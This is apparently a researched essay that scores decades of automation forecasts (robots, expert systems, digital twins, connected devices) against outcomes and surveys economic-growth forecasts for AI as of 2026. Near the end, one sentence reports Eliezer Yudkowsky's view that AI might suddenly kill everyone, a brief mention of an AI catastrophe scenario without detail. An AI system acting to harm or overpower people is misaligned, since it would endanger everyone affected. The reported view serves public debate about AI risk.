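A forecaster can also work out which jobs machines could do and then calculate how many machines those jobs would take. Ayres assumed one robot for every two semi-skilled machine operatives and calculated that American factories could use 3 to 4 million robots. He thought this figure was much too high if robots worked around the clock, and he did not expect robots to replace all operatives for at least 30 to 40 years.

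Ayres estimated that robots, flexible manufacturing systems and computer-aided design had reached no more than about 1 percent of their potential. He concluded that past experience was of very little use in predicting how fast they would grow. That was sensible, because an estimate of a technology's potential does not show how quickly it will be reached.

Estimates of how many companies could benefit from robots are also useful for selling them. The Robotic Industries Association's *North American Robotics Shipments Grow in 2013 While New Orders Contract* (2014) quoted its representative Jeff Burnstein as saying that many observers thought only about 10 percent of the American companies that could benefit from robots had installed any. Robots had been on sale for more than 50 years by then. It is more likely that the estimate left out some of the costs than that nine out of ten companies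 had overlooked a good investment. In the early 1980s, for example, Engelberger of Unimation thought that installing fewer than three robots at one site was uneconomical because of the maintenance they needed. Robots have improved since then, so some of the companies in Burnstein's estimate may only recently have become realistic customers.

### Studying the best factories

A case study can show that a technology works and how a particular firm made it work. Forecasts based on that result can be wrong when they apply it to firms that have not done the same preparation.

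Ingersoll Milling Machine, one of the five leaders the National Research Council visited, built a $20 million system in which three groups of linked machines replaced 40 separate machine tools. According to Ayres, Ingersoll planned to make 25,000 different parts a year on it, 70 percent of them one at a time. The company had been developing the system for more than a decade. It also took two years to replace 1,300 computer programs and 225 separate files so that orders, designs, schedules and bills could share the same data. Counting only the machines saved would leave out much of this work. Ayres doubted that Ingersoll had fully reached its goal, and thought such systems might prove to be "over-ambitious failures".

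Even detailed budgets could leave too little for reorganisation. Hunt and Hunt reproduced typical costs from a study for the Department of Transportation. The total for a single robot was $125,000, including $55,000 for the robot itself, $10,000 for production lost during start-up and only $3,000 for training. A welding system with twelve robots cost $2.5 million, including 1 percent for training. Robot users consistently told Hunt and Hunt that start-up took longer than expected. GM's Hamtramck plant was still running at half capacity a year after it opened, and allowances of this size would have fallen far short there.

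### Building a model

The most sophisticated forecasts came from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna where Ayres also worked. Tani (1987), in *Future Penetration of Advanced Industrial Robots in the Japanese Manufacturing Industry*, combined two relationships that economists often use. The first is a learning curve, in which robots get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience:

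robot price = B × (total robots produced so far)^−0.146

B is a constant. With this exponent, the price falls by 9.6 percent each time total production doubles. The other relationship comes from a production function, an equation for how workers and robots together produce output. If firms choose the cheapest mix of the two, then

robots per worker = k × (annual wage ÷ robot price)^3.5

where k is another constant. A 10 percent fall in the price of robots therefore raises the number of robots per worker by about 45 percent. The two equations also reinforce each other. Higher wages lead firms to buy more robots, which makes robots cheaper, which leads firms to buy still more.

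Tani estimated the equations from only six years of data, 1980 to 1985. They fitted those years well, but small changes in the assumptions produced very different forecasts:

| Forecasting method | Advanced robots in Japanese factories, 1995 |
|---|---|
| Main model, wages not growing | 117,500 |
| Main model, wages growing 2% a year | 365,200 |
| Main model, wages growing 4% a year | 1,184,000 |
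| Alternative model, using price relative to wages | 155,000 |
| Japanese trade association's survey of users | 327,400 |
| S-shaped growth curve | at most 141,600 |

After ten years, wages that grow by 4 percent a year are only 21 percent higher than wages that grow by 2 percent, but the model predicts more than three times as many robots. Higher wages alone would roughly double the number, and the feedback through robot prices accounts for the rest. Tani concluded that the main model was too sensitive to wages to forecast reliably.

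The S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, fitted the past almost perfectly, but its ceiling was less than half of the main model's central forecast. In the early years of growth, many different curves fit the few available data points, so a good fit is weak evidence about where growth will stop. The main model's agreement with the trade association's survey is not much stronger evidence, because it depends on assuming that wages would grow by 2 percent.

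The model also fixed the cost of a complete installation at 2.07 times that of the robot. For this ratio to hold, engineering, fittings and installation would have to get cheaper as quickly as the robot did, although they depend on skilled work that differs from factory to factory. Still, Tani's readers could see how much the answer depended on wages, which they could not see from the Michigan panel's figure of 150,000 robots.

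### The errors that recur

Six errors recur across these methods. In the chain s × a × u × g, where s is the share of the economy's costs exposed to a technology, a is adoption, u is intensity of use and g is the net saving, each error raises at least one term:

| Error | Term affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treating potential as adoption | a | By just after 2005, robots had replaced about a third of the workers that the robots of 1981 could in theory have replaced |
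| Treating plans as use | a | Gartner's 75 percent for digital twins included only 13 percent already using them |
| Treating the best plants as typical | u and g | The average American flexible manufacturing system ran at 52 percent of capacity, against 84 percent in Japan |
| Leaving out upkeep and reorganisation | g, then u as firms give up | Companies stopped using most early expert systems within five years |
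| Projecting growth from a tiny base | a | American robots were supposed to grow from 7,000 to 100,000 or more in eight years, and reached about 37,000 |
| Changing the definition afterwards | a, as measured | A Delphi forecast about all new machine tools seemed to come true when Ayres counted only numerically controlled ones |

The last error is to check a forecast against the wrong total, which can make it look more accurate than it was. A Delphi survey of 1977–78 by the Society of Manufacturing Engineers predicted that 15 percent of new machine tools would go into flexible manufacturing systems or similar uses by 1987. Ayres wrote that figures from Finland confirmed this, because 60 of the 300 numerically controlled tools sold there each year, or 20 percent, were for such systems. But the forecast covered all machine tools. In the United States, numerically controlled tools made up a third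 of purchases in 1983. If the proportion in Finland was similar, only about 7 percent of all new tools there went into flexible systems, less than half the forecast. Ayres made this error despite being generally sceptical of market forecasts.

Most of the errors make forecasts too high. Adoption and intensity of use are fractions, so neither can be more than 1. A forecaster who forgets that some firms won't buy a technology, or that buyers will use it for only part of the work, is implicitly setting one of these fractions to 1. The net saving has no such limit, but forgetting a cost always makes it look larger. Forecasters can most easily underestimate the share of work exposed to the technology, because people may later find uses that nobody has thought of.

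### Sellers, analysts and outsiders

Robot makers wanted customers and investors to believe that the market would grow. Brokerages such as Daiwa and Prudential-Bache, where Laura Conigliaro worked, could also benefit from clients' interest in a fast-growing industry. Market-research firms had a similar incentive, since few companies will pay for a detailed report on a market that isn't growing. Sceptics may therefore have published fewer forecasts than enthusiasts. For example, the sceptic at Williamsburg made a comment but did not offer a rival forecast.

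The robot forecasts for 1990 fit this explanation only loosely. Engelberger, who sold robots, forecast badly, and the two investment analysts did somewhat better. But the trade association did better still, and the Michigan panel, drawn mostly from customers, did as badly as Engelberger. The customers' employees on the panel may have championed robots inside their own companies, and so had a reason to be optimistic even though they had nothing to sell.

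Robot makers also seem to have believed much of what they said. Their investment peaked at $22 million in 1986, when sales had already stopped growing. BXA found that the industry lost money in four of the five years from 1985 to 1989 and used only 54 percent of its production capacity in 1989. If the companies had known their forecasts were inflated, they would have had little reason to build factories they could not fully use.

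Some of the wildest predictions came from people who did not make robots. The policy writer Pat Choate expected robots and foreign competition to displace 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers, many of them by the late 1980s, when American manufacturing employed only about 20 million people. The Secretary of Labor said that half the workers in any factory might be engineers, technicians and other white-collar specialists by 1990. Robot makers complained to Hunt and Hunt about "off-the-wall" predictions in the press.

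Hunt and Hunt had no commercial interest in robots. A Michigan state committee had asked them to study how robots would affect jobs and training, and they rejected the extreme claims by checking them against the number of robots anyone expected. They also gave good reasons why growth might be slower than expected, including a shortage of engineers, high costs, the short payback periods that companies demanded and the difficulty of spreading a technology from one industry to another. Yet only the low end of their range, 50,000 robots, was close to the actual number. The midpoint, 75,000, was no more accurate than the trade association's lowest forecast.

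Hunt and Hunt's range mainly allowed for uncertainty about the economy. The low forecast assumed growth of 2 percent a year and high interest rates, while the high one assumed growth of 3.5 percent and lower rates. The American economy actually grew by about 4 percent a year from 1982 to 1990, but the number of robots fell short of even the low forecast of 50,000. Their independence kept them from making absurd claims, but they relied on much the same experts, company plans and market estimates as everyone else, which may be why 50,000 seemed like a cautious number.

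### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasts of industrial technology that turned out too low are harder to find. The Williamsburg panel's forecast for 1985 was too low, but robots exceeded it only during a temporary boom. McKinsey's estimates for connected devices were too low by about a third for homes, but much too high for factories. Official forecasters in the mid-1990s underestimated national productivity growth by more than half, although they were predicting the whole economy rather than one technology.

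Computer-aided design is a less certain case because, without a clear earlier forecast, nobody can say how far it exceeded expectations. But it did much better than most factory automation. Ayres reported that companies installed about 1,500 systems in 1980 and 11,000 in 1985, growth of nearly 50 percent a year. The technology continued to spread through American plants between 1988 and 1993, while the share of plants with robots fell.

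Computer-aided design and home devices had an important advantage over robots because people could start using them without rearranging a production line. Hunt and Hunt drew the same distinction between robots and computers. A company could use a computer for its accounts and records without changing the factory, but a robot had to fit into the production process itself. This may be one reason the number of computers had grown so much faster than the number of numerically controlled machine tools.

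Computing also got cheaper much faster than robots did. Ayres estimated that the cost of electronic logic had fallen by a factor of about a million since vacuum tubes. In Tani's data, the price of an advanced Japanese robot fell by 39 percent from 1980 to 1985, while the total number produced rose 25-fold. Factories saved proportionally less, because if the robot made up 34 to 44 percent of the cost of an installation, as in the American examples, that price drop would have made the whole installation only 13 to 17 percent cheaper.

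## Base rates: how far off and how late

At least 37 forecasts about automation and productivity since the 1970s include a quantity and a date and can be compared with a later figure. The outcome fell short of the forecast in 33 of them. Where a forecaster gave a range, the table shows the ratio for the midpoint, with the ratios for the two ends in brackets.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Target year | Outcome | Outcome ratio | Delay (years) |
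|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robots in use, US** | | | | | |
| Tech Tran, 1983 | 69,200 | 1990 | 37,000 | 0.53 | 7 |
| Hunt and Hunt, 1983 | 50,000–100,000 | 1990 | 37,000 | 0.49 (0.37–0.74) | 3–10 |
| Trade association, 1981 | 75,000–100,000 | 1990 | 37,000 | 0.42 (0.37–0.49) | 7–10 |
| Aron, 1981 | 94,000–95,000 | 1990 | 37,000 | 0.39 | 10 |
| Conigliaro, 1982 | 122,000 | 1990 | 37,000 | 0.30 | 12 |
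| Engelberger, 1980 | 150,000 | 1990 | 37,000 | 0.25 | 14–15 |
| Michigan panel, 1982 | 150,000 | 1990 | 37,000 | 0.25 | 14–15 |
| **Units sold in a year, US** | | | | | |
| Williamsburg panel, 1977 | 1,300 robots | 1980 | 1,450 | 1.1 | none |
| Williamsburg panel, 1977 | 3,300 robots | 1985 | 6,200 | 1.9 | early |
| Williamsburg panel, 1977 | 12,200 robots | 1990 | 4,900 | 0.40 | 7 |
| Tech Tran, 1983 | 19,200 robots | 1990 | 4,900 | 0.26 | over 15 |
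| Aron, 1981 | 21,575 robots | 1990 | 4,900 | 0.23 | over 15 |
| Conigliaro, 1982 | 31,350 robots | 1990 | 4,900 | 0.16 | 26 |
| Michigan panel, 1982 | 33,333 robots | 1990 | 4,900 | 0.15 | over 26 |
| Engelberger, 1980 | 40,000 robots | 1990 | 4,900 | 0.12 | over 26 |
| Harmon's newsletter, a year ahead | 7,000 mid-priced expert-system tools | 1989 | 4,500 | 0.64 | unknown |
| Harmon's newsletter, a year ahead | 400 mainframe expert-system tools | 1989 | 237 | 0.59 | unknown |
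| **Spending, US** | | | | | |
| Williamsburg panel, 1977 | $700 million on robots | 1990 | $517 million | 0.74 | unknown |
| INPUT, 1985 | $900 million on robots | 1989 | $332 million at most | 0.37 | unknown |
| Aron, 1981 | $1.9 billion on robots | 1990 | $330 million | 0.17 | unknown |
| Conigliaro, 1982 | over $2 billion on robots | 1990 | $330 million | 0.16 | unknown |
| Predictions recalled by Time | $4 billion on robots | 1990 | $517 million | 0.13 | unknown |
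| Ovum, 1988 | Expert-system market 3.7 times larger | 1993 | about half that size | 0.5 | unknown |
| INPUT, 1985 | $685 million on expert systems | 1990 | about $200 million | 0.3 (0.17–0.48) | over 3 |
| Cited by Stevenson and colleagues | $4 billion on expert systems | 1990 | $270–450 million | 0.1 | over 3 |
| **Adoption** | | | | | |
| PwC, mid-2010s | Over 80% of companies with digitised value chains | five years on | 71% using any Industry 4.0 application in 2025 | at most 0.89 | unknown |
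| Gartner, 2017 | Half of large industrial companies using digital twins | 2021 | 33% of German manufacturers in 2022 | 0.66 (0.2–1.5) | about 4 |
| Gartner, 2019 | Two-thirds of companies with connected devices using twins | 2022 | 33% of German manufacturers | 0.50 | over 3 |
| Society of Manufacturing Engineers, 1977–78 | 15% of new machine tools in flexible systems | 1987 | about 7%, in Finland | 0.44 | unknown |
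| **Jobs, US** | | | | | |
| Cetron and O'Toole, 1982 | 1.5 million robot technicians | 1990 | 37,000 at the very most | 0.02 | never |
| Newsweek, about 1982 | 800,000 people building robots | 1990 | 1,345 | 0.002 | never |
| **Productivity growth, US** | | | | | |
| Official forecasters, mid-1990s | Just over 1% a year | 1996–2000 | 2.8% | about 2.5 | early |
| Jorgenson and colleagues, 2004 | 2.6% a year | next decade | 1.5% | 0.58 | unknown |
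| Forecasters generally, mid-1970s | A return to about 2.9% a year | later 1970s and 1980s | 1.2–1.4% | 0.45 | about 20 |
| **Value of connected devices, world** | | | | | |
| McKinsey, 2015, homes | $60–100 billion | 2020 | $90–160 billion | 1.56 | early |
| McKinsey, 2015, all uses | $1.1–3.6 trillion | 2020 | $0.74–1.6 trillion | 0.50 (0.44–0.67) | unknown |
| McKinsey, 2015, factories | $350–1,075 billion | 2020 | $140–360 billion | 0.35 (0.33–0.40) | unknown |

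Aron and Conigliaro gave their spending forecasts in 1980 dollars, so the table converts the $517 million of orders in 1990 to about $330 million at 1980 prices. Gill likewise found that the expert-system market turned out smaller than the $4 billion forecast "by an order of magnitude".

The longest delays are in annual robot sales. In 2016, American factories installed 31,400 robots by the IFR's count, the first time they reached the annual number Conigliaro had forecast for 1990. The IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts their 2025 installations at almost 38,500, the third-highest number ever. That is still below Engelberger's forecast for 1990.

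The delays for robots in use are interpolated from two trade association estimates, but a separate count supports them. North America had just under 100,000 robots at the end of 2001, according to *2001 was a record year for robot investment in Europe* (2003), a summary of a United Nations survey. By that count, the forecasts of 100,000 for 1990 were about 11 years late, rather than the 10 years shown in the table.

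### Medians and ranges

The median is the middle ratio when the ratios are in order, or the average of the middle two. It is a better summary than the mean here because one very high or very low ratio barely affects it.

| Group | Ratios in order | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in use | 0.25, 0.25, 0.30, **0.39**, 0.42, 0.49, 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.25–0.74 |
| Units sold | 0.12, 0.15, 0.16, 0.23, **0.26, 0.40**, 0.59, 0.64, 1.1, 1.9 | 0.33 | 0.12–1.9 |
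| Spending | 0.1, 0.13, 0.16, **0.17, 0.3**, 0.37, 0.5, 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.1–0.74 |
| Adoption | 0.44, **0.50, 0.66**, 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.2–1.5 |
| Productivity growth | 0.45, **0.58**, 2.5 | 0.58 | 0.45–2.5 |
| Value | 0.35, **0.50**, 1.56 | 0.50 | 0.33–1.6 |

The ranges include the endpoints of forecasters' own ranges and, for adoption, the results of rival surveys. There are only two job forecasts, too few for a useful median. The median delay for robots in use was about 10 years, longer than the seven to ten years that most forecasters looked ahead.

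These medians don't show that people forecast productivity better than spending. Jorgenson and colleagues' ratio of 0.58 compares growth rates. Over ten years, growth of 2.6 percent a year raises productivity by 29 percent and growth of 1.5 percent a year raises it by 16 percent, so productivity ended at 90 percent of the level the forecast implied. Adoption forecasts have a different advantage, because they can't exceed 100 percent of companies, while sales forecasts have no upper limit.

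### Forecasts that cannot be scored

Some well-known forecasts are missing from the table because they lacked a number or a date. They include the CIRP panel's predictions for 1980 and 1985, the "intelligent factories" expected before 1980, and the claim that computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM) was inevitable.

Other forecasts gave numbers, but no later measurement matches them. No count of new machine tools fits the description in the CIRP panel's forecast for 1990, and the Yankee Group's forecast of 280 flexible manufacturing systems could be right or wrong depending on how such a system is defined. INPUT forecast a factory automation market of $27.2 billion in 1989, then changed its categories. Two years into the forecast, the market was at about 64% of the level expected by then. Tanner and Adolfson's study for the Department of Transportation, which Hunt and Hunt used, forecast 18,500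 to 35,700 robots in North American car plants in 1990. The national count doesn't separate out car plants, but the top of that range nearly equals the total for the whole United States. This comparison omits forecasts of a $20 billion to $30 billion programmable automation market in 1990 because analysts disagreed about what that market included.

Forecasts of economic benefits were the hardest to check. The table leaves out Gartner's forecast of a 10 percent gain in effectiveness because Gartner didn't define the measure. It also leaves out the German estimates of €78 billion and €425 billion because nobody can separate those gains from ordinary growth.

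Ayres and Miller suggested that robots might replace almost all factory operatives by 2025. Their suggestion was too tentative to score, but it was far from coming true. American manufacturers had 307 robots per 10,000 employees, according to preliminary IFR figures reported by I-Connect007. If each robot does the work of two people, robots do the work of about 6 people for every 100 employees.

In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser described meeting the same obstacles when he looked for old forecasts that could guide a grant-making foundation. He added that forecasters rarely state how confident they are, and that there is usually no simple baseline to compare their forecasts with. Hunt and Hunt partly avoided both problems. They were "reasonably confident" that the number of robots would not exceed 100,000, and it didn't. They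 also printed past growth rates for computers and numerically controlled tools, which can serve as baselines. The computer baseline has a ratio of 0.84, better than any of the experts' forecasts, and the tool baseline has a ratio of 1.8.

### Limits of the sample

The 37 forecasts are much less informative than 37 independent tests would be. Eighteen of them concern the American robot market in 1989 or 1990, and seven of those are checked against the same count of 37,000 robots. All eighteen depended on the same boom and slump in carmakers' orders. Several forecasters also appear more than once, including Aron and Conigliaro with three entries each, and a forecaster who overestimates robot sales will usually overestimate spending and the number of robots in use as well.

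Grouping the forecasts by technology gives a smaller typical overestimate. The median ratio of outcome to forecast is 0.28 for the twenty forecasts of robot numbers and spending, 0.5 for the five about expert systems, and 0.58 for the six about digital twins and connected factories or homes. If each technology counts as one observation, the median is 0.5, so the typical forecast was about twice the outcome rather than three or four times. But three observations are too few to establish a rate with any confidence.

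Famous failures are also over-represented. People still quote the forecast of 1.5 million robot technicians because it was so wrong, but nobody has a reason to reprint a dull sales forecast that came true. Harmon's newsletter is an example of another way misses get into the sample. Its predictions for 1989 were mostly right by its own count, but few included numbers, and the two in the table were both too high.

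The productivity forecasts are the weakest part of the sample. There are only three, none of which predicted the effect of a particular technology, and the official one from the mid-1990s was too low. The sample therefore provides very little evidence about how badly people forecast the economic effects of new machines, though it provides a good deal about how badly they forecast purchases of them.

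### United Nations and IFR projections

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe and the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) forecast robot sales regularly, so their record depends less on memorable failures. *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* forecast that world sales would grow by about 8 percent a year, from 71,000 robots in 1998 to 97,000 in 2002. Steady growth would have meant sales of 77,000 in 1999, 83,000 in 2000 and 90,000 in 2001. Actual sales were nearly 80,000, almost 99,000 and 78,100, or 1.04, 1.19 and 0.87 times those figures. The forecast therefore looked too low after two years and too high after three.

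The regional forecasts were less accurate than the total. Sales in Japan were forecast to recover gradually to 43,000 by 2002, but they reached almost 47,000 in 2000 and fell to 28,400 in 2001. American sales in 2001 were about a quarter below forecast, while European sales were slightly above.

After that slump, the forecasters expected North American sales of just over 14,000 in 2005. Companies there ordered 18,228.

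| Year made | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | World sales on course for 90,000 in 2001 | 78,100 | 0.87 |
| 2002 | North American sales of 14,000 in 2005 | 18,228 ordered | 1.30 |
| 2017 | 451,000 robots in use in China in 2017 | 473,000 | 1.05 |
| 2017 | Over 1.7 million robots installed worldwide, 2017–2020 | under 1.69 million | below 0.99 |
| 2018 | 625,000 installed worldwide in 2021 | 500,000–553,000 | 0.80–0.88 |
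| 2019 | 421,000 installed worldwide in 2019 | 381,000 | 0.90 |
| 2019 | About 591,000 installed worldwide in 2022 | about 553,000 | 0.94 |
| 2025 | 575,000 installed worldwide in 2025 | about 601,000 | 1.04 |

The forecasts come from the UN surveys, IFR (2017), Vision Systems Design's *Global industrial robot supply to increase significantly over next few years* (2017), the IFR's *President's Report* (2018), and Müller, in *Strong performance in the US, Europe and Japan*. Some outcomes are bounds or estimates. Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025) reported that installations exceeded 500,000 in 2024 for the fourth year in a row and were 2 percent below the 2022 record.

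Taking the middle of the 2018 range and the upper bound for 2017–2020, the median ratio is about 0.96, far better than for the American forecasts of the 1980s. But most of these forecasts looked no more than four years ahead, and the market was already large, so the ratio could be close to 1 even when the forecast increase was far off. In 2018 the IFR expected annual installations to rise by 244,000 in four years, from 381,000 to 625,000. They rose by 119,000 to 172,000, or 49 to 70 percent of the expected increase. The number of robots in the United States rose by 44 percent of the increase implied by the middle of Hunt and Hunt's range, so the IFR's advantage is much smaller by this measure. Annual installations had still not reached 625,000 by 2025, four years after the target date.

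The IFR now expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If growth falls short by as much as it did after the 2018 forecast, installations in 2029 will be between 700,000 and 745,000.

The same organisations did much worse with a newer product. In 1999 they expected companies to install almost 24,000 professional service robots, such as milking and surgical robots, over four years. In the first three years, the number in use rose from about 5,000 to 12,000. Assuming the forecast was for a steady pace of installation, that increase was about 0.4 times the number expected by then. The 2002 survey forecast another 25,000 over the next four years, almost the same forecast moved three years later.

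Outcomes can be uncertain too. AgriTechTomorrow's *OUTLOOK on World Robotics Report 2019 by IFR* (2019) gave the IFR's preliminary count for 2018 as 384,000 robots, but the IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019) gave the final count as 422,271. That revision is as large as many of the forecast errors. Numbers of robots in use are even less certain, because statisticians estimate them from past sales. The UN survey put the world total for 2001 at 757,000 if robots last 12 years and 1,020,000 if they last 15.

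### Studies of other technology forecasts

Researchers have scored larger and more varied collections of forecasts, with these results:

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | The event happened close to the forecast date | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts at least 10 years ahead, on many subjects | Same rule | 35% |
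| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Favourable average rating from eight judges | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | The technology was available anywhere | 76% |

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) allowed an error of 30 percent of the time between the forecast and its target date, so a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late. None of the forecasts of robots in use in 1990 would meet this standard. Even the best, Hunt and Hunt's low figure of 50,000, was reached three to four years late, and the limit for that forecast would have been a little over two years.

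Of nine features that Fye and colleagues tested, only the method and the time horizon clearly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) found that forecasts that extended quantitative trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for expert forecasts. However, the expert forecasts came almost entirely from one 1964 report, so the difference may partly reflect that report's weaknesses. Some of its predictions described things that already existed, such as a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers.

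Mullins found that longer-range forecasts were no less accurate. The success rate was 34 percent at ten years and 36 percent beyond twenty. But all these forecasts were long-term, and the 30 percent rule gives a thirty-year forecast an 18-year window to come true. Economic forecasts did worst, at 18 percent, compared with 37 percent for technology forecasts.

Both studies found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This seems to contradict the record of industrial automation, but Mullins could calculate a timing error only for events that had happened, which covered 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. A forecast of something that never happened therefore could not count as late. Mullins also excluded twelve outliers whose events happened more than 23 years after the forecast date.

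Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, examined a list of forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. Judges rated about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication as correct, but fewer than half in every other field. For example, they rated "pervasive business use of computers" as correct and human hibernation as incorrect. Muehlhauser (2017) argued that Kahn and Wiener had probably expected 90 to 95 percent of the list to come true. If so, about half as many forecasts came true as they expected, which happens to match the middle ratio for the three automation technologies.

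Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar divide. Ten senior Army scientists scored forecasts from the 1990s for accuracy, and the average was 0.87 out of 1 for information technologies and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical technologies. The forecasts came from five authors or projects, one of them a novelist. Kott and Perconti left out vague predictions and did not count technologies that all five missed.

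Their standard was also much easier to meet than those in the automation table. A forecast counted as true if any developed country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or even an experimental system in use. They chose this standard because adoption also depends on markets and politics. A forecast that robots would assemble small parts by 1990 would have counted as true by 1983, when General Motors and Unimation were already trying out such a robot. General Motors' plan to have 5,000 assembly robots by 1990 was a much riskier prediction about the same technology.

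## What is forecast for AI and what has been measured by late 2026

Forecasts of what AI will add to annual economic growth range from about a tenth of a percentage point to nearly 30 points, a factor of more than 200. By comparison, the highest forecast of how many robots the United States would have in 1990 was three times the lowest. Most of the AI growth forecasts run into the 2030s or beyond, so nobody can calculate their outcome ratios yet. Several forecasts of AI's abilities, sales and use were for dates that have now passed, and most of those were too low.

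### What experts expect

The newest large survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), it polled 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy research, 38 people with very good forecasting records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run.

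Respondents also considered three scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant; in the moderate one, it can run semi-autonomous research laboratories; and in the rapid one, it surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 percent chance and the rapid one 14 percent, which leaves 39 percent for the slow one.

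Even with rapid AI progress, the respondents expected economic growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, compared with 2.4 percent in 2025. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the researchers' passage reporting these figures. The respondents also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall to 55 percent, from about 62 percent now. With fewer people working, output per worker would have to grow about half a percentage point a year faster than output per person.

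Respondents gave a growth rate without showing how they reached it, so their answers can't be split neatly into the chain s × a × u × g (the share of costs exposed, adoption, intensity of use and net saving). But they expected large advances in what AI can do, which raises s, and only slightly faster growth. They must have thought that firms would be slow to adopt AI, would use it lightly or would save little, or that the work AI can't do would hold back the rest. The experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

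### Estimates built from tasks

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in 2024. His method is almost exactly the chain. He took about 20 percent of work tasks as exposed to AI, and labour as 57 percent of the cost of those tasks. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of the exposed tasks within ten years, and that it would cut labour costs by 27 percent where they did. That gives

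0.20 × 0.57 × 0.23 × 0.27 = 0.007

or a rise in total factor productivity (TFP) of about 0.7 percent over the whole decade. The effect on GDP is a little larger because firms also invest more. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) represents Acemoglu's forecast as an extra 0.12 percentage points of growth a year.

This estimate is low mainly because of the term for adoption and use, 0.23. If firms used AI for every exposed task, the total would be about 3 percent. Acemoglu's 27 percent saving also came from early experiments with weaker models.

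*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updates the estimated saving. In an experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers, people working with AI were 1.81 times as productive as those without it, and each year of model progress cut task time by another 8 percent. After five more years at that pace, AI users would need about 64 percent less time than unassisted workers. Because running AI costs so little compared with professional wages, the paper assumes that using it stays profitable and sets adoption and use close to 100 percent. It concludes that AI could raise American productivity by about 20 percent over the next decade.

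That conclusion looks too high even on the paper's own assumptions. If the exposed share is the same 20 percent that Acemoglu used, a 64 percent saving gives 0.20 × 0.57 × 0.64, or about 7 percent. The paper's 20 percent seems to come from multiplying by the 175 percent increase in output per hour instead of by the time saved. But the exposed labour is only about 11 percent of all costs, so AI could not save more than that even if it did the work for free. Output could rise further if people bought much more of this work as it got cheaper, but the paper assumes that the mix of tasks in the economy stays the same.

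Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 16 percent over ten years, according to a table of estimates in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026). The forecast assumed widespread adoption, so that ten-year period has arguably not started. Its annual figure is about 12 times Acemoglu's, although both estimates start from lists of tasks that AI could do.

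### Models in which AI does research

A saving on existing work can happen only once. Suppose AI did, for free, work that now makes up 40 percent of the economy's costs. If the freed workers and equipment moved to the remaining work, output could rise by about 67 percent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested in 2024 that growth of 30 percent a year or more was possible by the end of the decade, a rate that would pass that limit within two years. For such growth to last, AI would have to do nearly all work, including building more machines, or produce a stream of new ideas that keep raising productivity.

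Economists often describe the second possibility with an equation of this kind:

TFP growth = θ × R × A^(−β)

R is the amount of research, A is the current level of productivity, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as productivity rises. The climate study uses a similar term, in which AI's output drives the growth, and treats it as the automation of research.

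If β is 3, research has to grow by about 3 percent a year to keep TFP growing by 1 percent. If AI made research grow by 30 percent a year, TFP growth would rise to about 3 percent after five years and 6 percent after ten, and would level off at about 9 percent. These numbers are only illustrative. Growth could speed up more if higher output funded more AI research, and much less if research had to wait for laboratory experiments, clinical trials or new factories.

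None of these effects appears in s × a × u × g. According to the climate study, most published estimates of AI's effect on growth are conservative because they rely on historical data in which AI was a small part of information technology. Hardly any research was automated in the past, so historical data provide little evidence about automated research. That makes the low estimates uncertain, but it also means that the values given for β and the speed of automated research are mostly guesses.

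| Forecast | Added to growth, points a year | Adoption and use (a × u) | What it adds to the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey, 2026, median | 0.5 | not stated | nothing explicit |
| Expert survey, 2026, rapid progress | 1.1 by 2050 | not stated | fewer people working |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, 2025 | 1.8 | about 1 | models that improve every year |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.12 | 0.23 | some extra investment |
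| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | about 28 | about 1 | automated research |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | widespread adoption | not stated |

The additions use different baselines. The survey's median is compared with the usual medium-run forecast, its rapid case with 2025 growth, and Aschenbrenner's figure with the recent trend in world GDP.

Someone can forecast ordinary economic growth and still expect AI to be important. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, as expecting growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone.

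### Productivity growth so far

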